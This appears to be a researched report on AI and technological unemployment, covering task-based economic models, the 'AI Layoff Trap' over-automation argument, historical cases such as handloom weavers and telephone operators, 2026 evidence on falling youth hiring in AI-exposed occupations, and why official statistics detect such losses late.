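Here *W* is the wage, *L* is the number of workers, *Y* is output and *h* is the share of tasks that people do. The left-hand side is the total wage bill, a measure of demand for labour. Automation lowers *h* (the displacement effect), but it also cuts costs and so raises *Y* (the productivity effect). New tasks for people raise *h* again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

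Suppose people do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks and output is 100. Machines then take over six of the tasks.

| | Share of tasks done by people | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 100 | 60.0 |
| Small productivity gain | 54% | 103 | 55.6 |
| Large productivity gain | 54% | 115 | 62.1 |
| Small gain, then new tasks | 59% | 103 | 60.8 |

Without new tasks, output must rise by about 11% for the wage bill to recover. In this version of the model, machines that do the six tasks at 40% below the human cost would raise output by only about 3%. To raise it by 15%, they would have to do the tasks for about a tenth of the human cost. A firm would buy either machine. This is why *Automation and New Tasks*, a later paper by the same authors, concludes that the danger to employment comes from "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little.

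The table assumes that the amount of capital stays the same, but higher returns attract investment, which raises output further. If investment continues until the rate of return falls back to its old level, the average wage in this simple model always ends up higher than before, though workers receive a smaller share of national income. An optimist can therefore treat the second row as temporary. But this result assumes that all workers are interchangeable. People whose tasks disappear can lose permanently even if the average wage rises.

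Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) also use the model to estimate these effects from industry data. They attribute slower US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

New tasks are the most disputed part of the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo identified a "horse equilibrium", in which technology impoverishes workers, but in their main case the economy avoids it because displaced workers become cheaper, which gives firms a reason to invent tasks for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that people are better than machines at the new tasks. Susskind argues that nobody invented new tasks for horses when they became cheap because machines were better at everything horses could do. As machines improve, he argues, they will also do more of the new work that growth and changing tastes create.

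For example, he compares AT&T, which had about 759,000 employees when it was the most valuable American company in 1964, with Apple, which had 132,000 when it held that position in 2018. This is weak evidence because it leaves out the people who work for Apple's suppliers or write software for its phones. His stronger point is the logical one that nothing in economics guarantees that people will be the cheapest way to do new tasks at a wage they can live on.

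### Lower wages or fewer jobs

A fall in demand for labour does not have to cause unemployment. In the second row of the table, the wage bill falls by about 7%. If wages can fall freely, everyone keeps their job and earns about 7% less. If wages cannot fall at all and the amount of capital stays the same, employment falls by about 15%. Employment falls by more than 7% because output shrinks as people stop working, which reduces the amount available for wages.

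Minimum wages, union contracts or employers' reluctance to cut anyone's pay in money terms may keep wages from falling. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada paper, models an economy where money wages cannot easily fall. In the model, AI reduces demand for labour in the short run even when it only makes workers more productive, probably because prices fall slowly and so sales do not keep up with output. Unemployment then rises unless the central bank supports spending, but the central bank cannot direct that support to the affected sector.

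This kind of unemployment should fade, but slowly enough to count as lasting for the people involved. If pay stays frozen while prices rise by 2% a year, a 7% cut in real wages takes nearly four years.

Efficiency wages can cause lasting unemployment. Employers often pay more than they need to fill a job, because workers who would lose something by being dismissed work harder and are less likely to quit. If pay fell until everyone could immediately find equally good work, workers would lose little by being dismissed. Employers therefore stop cutting pay while some people still want jobs at the going wage. Higher unemployment does let employers pay somewhat less, so a fall in demand for labour lowers wages as well as employment.

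Slow retraining causes joblessness even when there are enough vacancies. Susskind calls this frictional technological unemployment and distinguishes mismatches of skill, place and identity, the last meaning that people may refuse work that does not fit how they see themselves. In South Korea, half of the unemployed are graduates, and some of them may be holding out for the kind of job they studied for. In the United States, some men who lost factory jobs may feel they would rather not work than go into nursing or teaching young children, jobs in which more than nine in ten workers are women.

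The most extreme case is a market wage below the cost of living. There is always some wage at which a person is cheaper than a machine, but it may not cover food and rent. People then rely on benefits, savings or relatives, and many stop looking for work. Susskind calls this structural technological unemployment. Training cannot solve it because there is not enough adequately paid work to train people for. He thinks it would be serious even if only 15% to 20% of the population lacked adequately paid work.

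### The AI Layoff Trap

In all of these models, each firm automates for its own benefit, with consequences for workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms can also hurt one another, because the workers they lay off are their customers.

In the model, several identical firms sell to the same market, and each decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. Workers spend part of their income on the firms' products, but owners buy none of them. Displaced workers regain only part of their lost income. Automating gets harder as a firm does more of it.

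One of the paper's examples has seven firms. Put in dollars, a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. Each automated task saves the firm $70 but removes $35 of spending from the sector (half of the $70 in income that the worker does not recover). The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automates loses $5 in sales and its six rivals together lose $30.

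Each firm considers only its own $5. It keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into one more task reaches $65, which in this example happens when AI does 65% of tasks. If the firms maximised their joint profit, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. Their gain in profit, averaged over all tasks, would be about $6.10 per task instead of $1.60. Workers' total income would fall by about 25% instead of 46%. In symbols, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the lost spending, *N* is the number of firms and *k* measures how fast automating gets harder:

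- share automated under competition = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*
- share that maximises joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

Firms would over-automate even if they foresaw the consequences, because each one earns more by automating to 65% whatever its rivals do. An agreement to hold back would collapse unless somebody enforced it. Over-automation increases with the number of firms, and a monopolist would not over-automate at all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst over-automation in industries with many competitors, not among dominant technology companies. A sign of it would be profits that fall while firms are laying people off.

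They find that an automation tax of $30 per task would correct the problem in this example, because each firm would then pay for the sales it takes from its rivals. A universal basic income would not, because it adds the same amount to spending however much any firm automates. A profit tax would not either, because it takes the same fraction of any profit and so leaves the most profitable choice unchanged. Retraining and employee share ownership would only partly correct the problem.

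Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's equations do not fully support the claim that only a tax works. If retraining let displaced workers recover all their lost income, firms would no longer automate too much, and if it moved them into better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think either outcome is unlikely because displaced workers have historically suffered large, long-lasting losses of earnings. They also say that a basic income paid for out of profits would become the main policy once there was no human work left to protect. The basic-income campaigner Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, calls the paper's core idea good but disputes its verdict on basic income.

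Critics can question several of the assumptions. Owners spend some of their profits, which creates jobs in other industries even if little of the money returns to the firms that laid people off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich people mostly buy luxuries or save, and that a mass-market manufacturer cannot quickly switch to luxury goods. This is good reason to expect trouble in some industries, but it does not show that total demand falls.

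Lower prices also partly offset the losses in the basic model. Firms sell exactly as much after the layoffs as before, only at lower prices, so the losses are in money, but each dollar buys more. The paper acknowledges that its measure of welfare understates consumers' gains when AI raises output. In the blog post *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues more broadly that falling prices naturally restrain any downward spiral. He was criticising a widely read scenario by the firm Citrini Research, but his point also applies to this model. Falling prices are less help to people with fixed debts or no income.

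The most serious objection concerns interest rates. When income shifts from workers to owners, who save more, interest rates should fall until firms and households borrow and spend the extra savings. Total demand then recovers, and the case for the tax disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede this objection in an appendix, but argue that this adjustment fails when rates are already close to zero or when displaced workers cannot borrow to get through the transition. Their model has no interest rate, so it cannot show how often either condition would matter. In *The Demand Externality of Automation*, Bayraktar uses a fuller model in which people save, own shares and differ in wealth, and treats automation as a trade-off between higher productivity and less paid work.

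The case for the tax also assumes a closed economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that if only one country taxed automation, it could push automation abroad, much as Ricardo feared. Models with several countries address this problem directly.

### Possibility, date and size

Economic theory has settled that lasting technological unemployment is possible. It can happen if machines take over tasks faster than growth and new tasks create work for people, and if wages cannot or should not fall far enough to keep everyone employed. Officials who dismissed the idea as a fallacy were therefore wrong, even if they forecast total employment correctly.

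The models are much less useful for predicting when lasting unemployment will happen or how many people it will affect. In the task-based example, the wage bill falls if automation raises output by 10% and rises if it raises output by 12%. Nobody can forecast the productivity gains from a new technology that precisely, and forecasting tasks that nobody has invented yet is even harder. Waiting for better estimates can be reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct. How easy it is depends largely on how long displaced workers take to recover, which only evidence from earlier waves of automation can show.

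## How long job losses lasted in earlier waves of automation

People change jobs, retire and get pay rises whether or not a machine arrives, so any study of recovery needs a comparison. A telephone operator who was out of work ten years after her exchange closed might have left anyway to raise children. The best studies compare people or places that a technology reached with similar ones it had not. Older cases rarely allow this, so historians have to rely on averages.

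### Workers whose jobs disappeared

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how British handloom weavers' earnings fell, using figures that George Henry Wood compiled in 1910. Weavers earned an average of 20 shillings a week in 1806, about 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Pay in cotton factories stayed near 10 shillings between 1806 and 1820. After allowing for prices, weavers' earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and then fell further.

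| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | 394,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 | 330,000 |
| 1856 | 23,000 | 379,000 | 402,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |

Total employment in cotton fell after 1831 and took at least 25 years to pass its old level. The mills could not have absorbed the handloom weavers quickly, because in 1820 they employed about half as many people as handloom weaving did. The new machines also let owners replace skilled men with women and children, who could be paid less and were easier to control.

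Wood's averages cover whoever was weaving in a given year, so they cannot show how many weavers moved to better work and how many stayed in the trade until they died. Some of the earnings evidence also comes from inquiries that the weavers petitioned for, which gave witnesses a reason to exaggerate, but reports from people with no sympathy for the weavers describe the same decline.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the collapse in handloom weavers' earnings, but their figures only partly support this. Earnings had already more than halved by 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms and still had 240,000 handloom weavers. The number of weavers had grown by 30% since 1806 because the trade was easy to learn, and this alone would have pushed down pay. Power looms spread rapidly in the 1820s, reaching about 100,000 by 1833, so they better explain why earnings never recovered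 than why earnings first fell.

The records of American telephone operators are much better. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced operators with dial switching one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow women from one census to the next, because many had changed their surnames on marriage. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, both in places that had switched and in places that had not.

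Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at the next census if their city had switched. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Those who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. The full loss of pay was probably larger, because this estimate uses the typical pay of each occupation and so leaves out pay cuts within an occupation. The women had between one and nine years to recover before they were counted again, because censuses are ten years apart and a city could switch at any time between them.

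*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, is the standard study of how displaced workers' earnings change year by year. They used Pennsylvania's earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to compare people who left a firm during deep job cuts, after at least six years there, with similar workers who kept their jobs. Displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they left, dropped sharply on departure, and then partly recovered. Five years after leaving, they still earned about 25% less than expected. Even those who found work at similar firms had large losses.

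This study covers layoffs in general, and many of them had more to do with recession and the decline of steel than with new machines. It also leaves out people with no earnings in the state for a whole calendar year, so it misses some of the worst cases, as well as people who moved away and did well.

Losses look much smaller in a Dutch study of workers whose employers automated. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos, Salomons and van den Berge, 2019) compared workers at firms that had just spent heavily on automation with workers at firms that did so later. Over five years, the average worker lost about a tenth of one year's pay. This average includes the majority who kept their jobs, so the minority who lost theirs may still have suffered severe losses. Governments need studies like this one to learn how many people automation harms, while studies like the Pennsylvania one show how badly it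 can harm those who lose their jobs.

### Later workers and whole places

Young women who entered the labour market after telephone exchanges were automated did better than the women already working as operators. Automation cut the number of young operators in a city by 50% to 80% almost at once. Feigenbaum and Gross studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. The share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share in any kind of work did not fall. Growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up most of the difference. Older members of the group tended to take secretarial jobs, which paid about as well as operator jobs, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

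The margin of error on the employment estimate is about 0.8 points either way, so the study cannot firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. But secretarial and restaurant jobs grew far more than they would have if young women had spread across the remaining types of work in the usual proportions, which suggests that demand for these workers recovered.

Most of the growth in secretarial work after a city switched to dialling was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits the idea that employers create new tasks when suitable workers become available. Higher productivity does not explain the recovery, because telephone charges usually rose after a switch and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment fell after a switch.

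Research on mass layoffs also suggests that workers lose more when they are laid off during high unemployment. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter estimated that American men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the long run, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' earnings.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, each roughly the area within which people live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to industrial robots from its mix of industries and the growth of robots in those industries between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by about 0.4 percentage points and its wages by about 0.8%, compared with other zones. The estimated national effects were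 about half as large, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because robots also made goods cheaper for people elsewhere.

These national figures depend on a model of trade between zones. More than a third of the robots were in the car industry, so car-making areas heavily influence the results. The study covers only the period when robots were arriving and doesn't show whether the zones recovered later.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner, 2021) is a similar study of 402 German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. Areas with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in services, so total employment did not fall. Social security records for individuals showed that existing workers in exposed industries became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role. The loss fell mainly on young people, because factories had fewer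 openings for them. An earlier version of the study found that many machine operators with mid-level skills lost earnings.

German institutions may explain part of the contrast. Unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a firm, often accept slower pay growth in return for job security. This gives firms a reason to retrain workers they might otherwise dismiss. Apprenticeships may also make workers easier to retrain.

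Other explanations are possible. Germany makes many of the world's robots and exports cars and machinery, and foreign demand for these grew strongly during the period. It also had several times as many robots per worker as the United States, so the effect of one more robot may have differed. The German study's data end seven years later than the American study's and span a major labour market reform. With only two countries, researchers cannot separate these influences.

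The telephone study is a further reason to be cautious about crediting institutions with the recovery of total employment, because American operators had little protection and the young women who came after them still found work. But institutions may well affect which workers bear the losses. Existing workers bore most of them in the telephone case, while young workers did in Germany.

Some places have declined for much longer than any of these studies cover. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, reports that every region of the United Kingdom was at the top of the western European rankings for productivity and incomes until the 1970s, and that most are now at the bottom. Robots and computers replaced many well-paid factory jobs in that period, but customers were also spending more on services, and imports were rising. Regional decline can therefore last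 half a century, but this case does not show how much of it machines caused.

### The whole economy

None of these technologies caused lasting mass unemployment across a country. Acemoglu and Johnson note that while the weavers' earnings collapsed, output and employment grew in many other British industries. But real wages lagged far behind output per worker for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s, and found that the rate of profit doubled in the first half of the 19th century. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) quotes Allen's figure that real wages rose only 12% between 1780 and 1840, about a quarter of the rise in output per worker.

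Allen argues that factories competed with people who made goods by hand, so some workers gained, others lost, and the average barely changed. Wars, bad harvests and rapid population growth also held down living standards.

The size of the pause depends on how historians measure prices. Allen's price index implies that real wages rose by 25% between 1815 and 1851, while a rival index by the economic historian Gregory Clark implies 51%. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers bought, such as food, became more expensive relative to the goods they made. On Crafts's account, machines did not transfer income from workers to owners on the scale that Allen describes.

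The historical record contains a plausible but disputed case of technology holding back pay across a whole economy for decades, but no clear case of it reducing a country's total employment for that long.

### What national totals would have shown

A government that watched only national employment totals could have missed most of the harm to particular workers and places. The number of operators in the American telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, even though AT&T was already replacing them in many cities. The network was growing so fast that new jobs elsewhere outnumbered the losses.

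The effect of robots was also too small to see in national figures, though some car-making areas lost many jobs. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points. The same ratio fell by more than 4 points in the two years after the financial crisis began.

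The unemployment rate does not measure lasting pay cuts, and they are hard to see even in total wages. Suppose machines displace 500,000 people in a labour force of 160 million, and all of them find new jobs at three-quarters of their old pay. If they had earned the average wage, total wages fall by less than 0.1%, a drop that a single month of ordinary pay growth could hide.

The British Academy's *Stranded spinsters* calls the destruction of hand spinning a more significant case of technological unemployment than that of the handloom weavers. When machines took over cotton spinning in the late 1700s, cheap yarn created a boom in handloom weaving. This national success led many economists of the day to conclude, wrongly, that machinery would be just as painless in other trades.

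Governments can detect these losses using records that follow individuals, which many already hold for tax or social insurance, but this takes time. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan needed several years of earnings after each layoff to show that the losses lasted, and their study appeared about a decade after the layoffs began. The comparable evidence on telephone operators appeared about a century after AT&T started replacing them.

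### How far the results carry over to AI

AI could spread much faster than these technologies did. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began a large-scale programme only in the late 1910s, and automation took nearly a century in all. Each city changed over suddenly, but the country had decades to adjust. AI reaches employers as software, so it could affect the same occupation everywhere within a few years. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) expected most modern automation to arrive more gradually than a dial switchover did, giving future workers time to choose other careers, but that now looks less likely for office work.

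AI also affects a wider range of tasks than dial switching, which automated one job. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists or waitresses, because machines could not yet do that work. AI can do part of the work in many office occupations at once, including the secretarial work that many of these women took up.

In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. Spinning machines created work for weavers because people still had to weave the extra yarn by hand. When power looms mechanised weaving as well, there was no similar hand trade to expand. AI may create plenty of work where an essential step still needs people, but that work will last only until machines can do that step too.

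Schneider and Vipond argue that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent on the scale that AI's developers predict, and that evidence from the past fifty years could be misleading. If they are right, the best-measured cases, robots and dial telephones, are the least relevant, because each affected only a small part of the labour market. The records of the weavers and spinners of the Industrial Revolution are too poor to show what became of most individuals.

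The telephone study's findings on existing workers' losses probably apply to AI better than its findings on later workers' recovery. An experienced worker whose skills lose their value is likely to lose earnings whether the machine is a telephone switch or a language model. The next generation's prospects depend on how much other work is available, and we cannot infer that for AI from the telephone study.

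## What employment data show about AI, and how late they show it

Early data on AI show that older workers in highly exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs, while people in their early twenties have found it harder to get one. Nearly the reverse happened when American telephone exchanges became automatic. Experienced operators lost jobs and pay, and the young women who came after them mostly found other work.

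### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

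The study's best-known figure, a 19% gap, combines these two changes. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones, every 100 jobs would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19% fewer. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

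Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Layoffs do not explain it, because the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from the AI company Anthropic on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over to the AI. There was no such pattern in occupations where users mainly get help with their own work. One possible reason is that AI is good at tasks that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates have, while experienced workers also have know-how from practice.

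These losses are small next to the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those 57% removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% in the same period, and the study finds no evidence of widespread job loss.

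Large firms and AI-exposed jobs make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the national economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The main figures also leave out companies that started after January 2021, although *AI and the Two Margins of Work* suggests that many replacement jobs would appear at new companies. The results still hold when firms can enter and leave the sample, but the start-ups that use ADP may not be typical.

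### Is AI the cause?

Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the study as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025. One rival explanation is interest rates, which rose steeply in the United States in 2022 and 2023 and may have hit firms that employ many programmers and analysts especially hard. Another is remote work. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. A third is that demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI.

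Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each explanation by comparing occupations that were alike in that respect. The table gives the difference in young people's employment growth between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, at firms with records back to 2018.

| Held constant | Difference (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 |
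| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the difference. Education accounts for about half, and the rest could be due to chance. But holding education constant may hide part of AI's effect, because if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, it will most affect occupations with many graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which is hard to explain by weak demand for graduates.

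The timing is also ambiguous. The more and less exposed occupations had already moved apart during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations were back to roughly their earlier relative position, so the later fall is more than a return to normal. It also continued long after interest rates peaked. The study presents its findings as early indicators, not as a measurement of AI's effect. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody yet knows how large a part.

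Exposure scores are also crude. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, compares two White House offices that employ similar economists. Jason Furman ran one of them, the Council of Economic Advisers, and thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did. He thinks junior staff at the other, the National Economic Council, are safer because they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. A score for the occupation "economist" would be the same for both offices. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller than it is.

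### Graduates and office workers

A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), looks at what people studied instead of where they work. Among the most AI-exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession.

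The Stanford study, by contrast, found that employers had changed how many young people they employ but not their basic pay. The two findings are compatible, because a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop earns less even if no employer has cut programmers' pay.

The largest estimate covers white-collar workers of all ages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. According to the report, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The actual number is about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023, so much of the gap consists of jobs that the trend predicted but employers never created. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million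 jobs over the same period.

An estimate like this depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019, for any reason, the same 1.5 million jobs would be missing by now. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies were using it seriously. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, both of which the report mentions, fit the early decline better.

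Job postings provide more direct evidence. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

### France, Canada and Ireland

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist the work than in other occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The number of jobs did not necessarily fall by as much, because fewer contracts ended too, and a young worker who stays with one employer instead of moving to another reduces hires by one without changing employment. Total employment has followed about the same trend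 in firms that use AI intensively as in other firms.

Remote work complicates the French evidence too. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and notes that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. Because remote work and AI affect the same jobs, separating their effects takes a great deal of data.

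Statistics Canada is more sceptical. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the agency accepts that young people may be finding it harder to get work but does not think AI is necessarily to blame. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little AI exposure. A general hiring slowdown hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job, so the data would point towards AI only if hiring fell more in exposed jobs than in others.

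An Irish government report supports the findings of the French and American studies. According to Gizmodo, it found that AI had changed the labour market mainly through hiring and entry into work, and had displaced few existing workers. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United Kingdom.

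None of these studies can show whether the losses will last, because the young people concerned have been in the labour market for less than four years and some may still catch up. The data also end in mid-2026, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the more capable models that companies have released since.

### Why the OECD and the IMF saw little effect

In June 2026 the OECD reported "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from businesses' use of AI "at the industry level". *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that, in most economies, vacancies had grown more in the industries most exposed to AI than elsewhere over the year to April. In October Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far.

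Both statements are compatible with the Stanford study, which also found no widespread job loss. The OECD looked at industries and the Stanford study at occupations. If a bank hires ten fewer trainee analysts and ten more software engineers, employment in banking does not change. Combining age groups can also hide changes among people in their early twenties, because older workers greatly outnumber them.

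Vacancies are also an imperfect guide to jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI can lead employers to post more openings while trying less hard to fill them. Some vacancies are for people with digital skills, whom firms say they cannot find, so they do little to help a displaced clerk.

The same articles contain less reassuring figures. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among people aged 20 to 30 in AI-exposed roles rose by about 3 percentage points in 2025. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, cites IMF research showing that employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific has fallen by about 10%. A minister who read only each article's main finding could easily miss these figures.

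The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* describes AI's effect on total US employment as muted so far, but reports growing evidence of harm to junior workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) more cautiously concludes that existing studies cannot determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

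Firms' forecasts are mixed. In May, the Banque de France (2026) analysed a euro-area survey and found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more tended to expect faster employment growth. This may only mean that growing firms are quicker to buy new technology. Genre and Parpais analysed a survey of about 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

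### Why official statistics are slow

A company that lays off 1,000 people may have to notify the authorities, and many of those people will claim benefits, but nobody has to report a decision not to hire 1,000 people. According to Gizmodo, the accounting firm PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and its global chairman gave AI as the reason. Those jobs will not appear in any count of layoffs, and the unemployment rate will not include the people who would have filled them but found other jobs, stayed in education or stopped looking for work.

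The employment-to-population ratio reflects people who stop looking for work, but it also falls as the population ages. In November 2026 it was 59.3% in the United States, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the official figures. That is less than a percentage point above its level in October 2009, at the bottom of the slump, although unemployment is now only 4.0%. Ageing alone can move the ratio by several points, so a small effect from AI would be very hard to detect in it.

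Samples are also too small to follow particular occupations. If the 60,000 or so households in the US household survey contain 120,000 adults and all of them respond, each adult represents about 2,300 people. If an occupation employs 200,000 people aged 22 to 25, the survey would reach about 86 of them. A 19% fall in their employment would reduce that number by 16, to 70, but chance alone can easily produce a difference of 20 between two separate samples. Statisticians can reduce this error by combining several months of data, which delays the result.

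The jobs that new technologies create are also hard to identify in standard data, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* argues. Even the Stanford study sorts job titles using an official list of occupations from 2010. Slow statistics can therefore hide job creation as well as job losses.

Even national job totals are uncertain, as the US report for November 2026 shows. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The BLS also cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and lowered October's figure by 21,000, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Officials in Denial* (2026). The figures available in early November therefore included 78,000 jobs that were revised away a month later.

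The fall of 6,000 is well within the survey's margin of error of over 100,000 either way. Meanwhile, the unemployment rate, which comes from the separate household survey, dipped from 4.1% to 4.0%. Slower population growth may explain part of this difference, because an economy with fewer new workers can add fewer jobs without unemployment rising. Slower population growth would also make weak job growth a poor sign of technological unemployment.

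Neither survey would show whether technology caused a job loss, even if its counts were perfect. The household survey records whether unemployed people lost a job, left one or are looking for their first, but not whether a machine took over the work. A separate BLS survey counts hires, resignations and layoffs by industry, but does not collect data on occupations or technology.

### How long 30,000 lost jobs a month would take to show

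Suppose AI begins to remove 30,000 more American jobs a month than it creates, and nothing else changes. The BLS treats a monthly change of about 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate as large enough to stand out from sampling error. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is some 340,000 people. The time needed for the losses to stand out is:

- months = 340,000 ÷ monthly rise in unemployment

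| Displaced workers who keep looking for work | Monthly rise in unemployment | Months until it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 12 |
| Two-thirds | 20,000 | 17 |
| Half | 15,000 | 23 |

Even in the first row, unemployment would rise only from 4.0% to about 4.2% in a year, and few governments would treat that as an emergency.

The real wait would probably be longer, because the 0.2-point margin applies to comparisons between consecutive months, when about three-quarters of the households in the survey are the same. Only about half are the same a year later, so the error in a yearly comparison is larger. If the two samples shared no households, the margin would be about 420,000 people and the wait in the first row would be 14 months.

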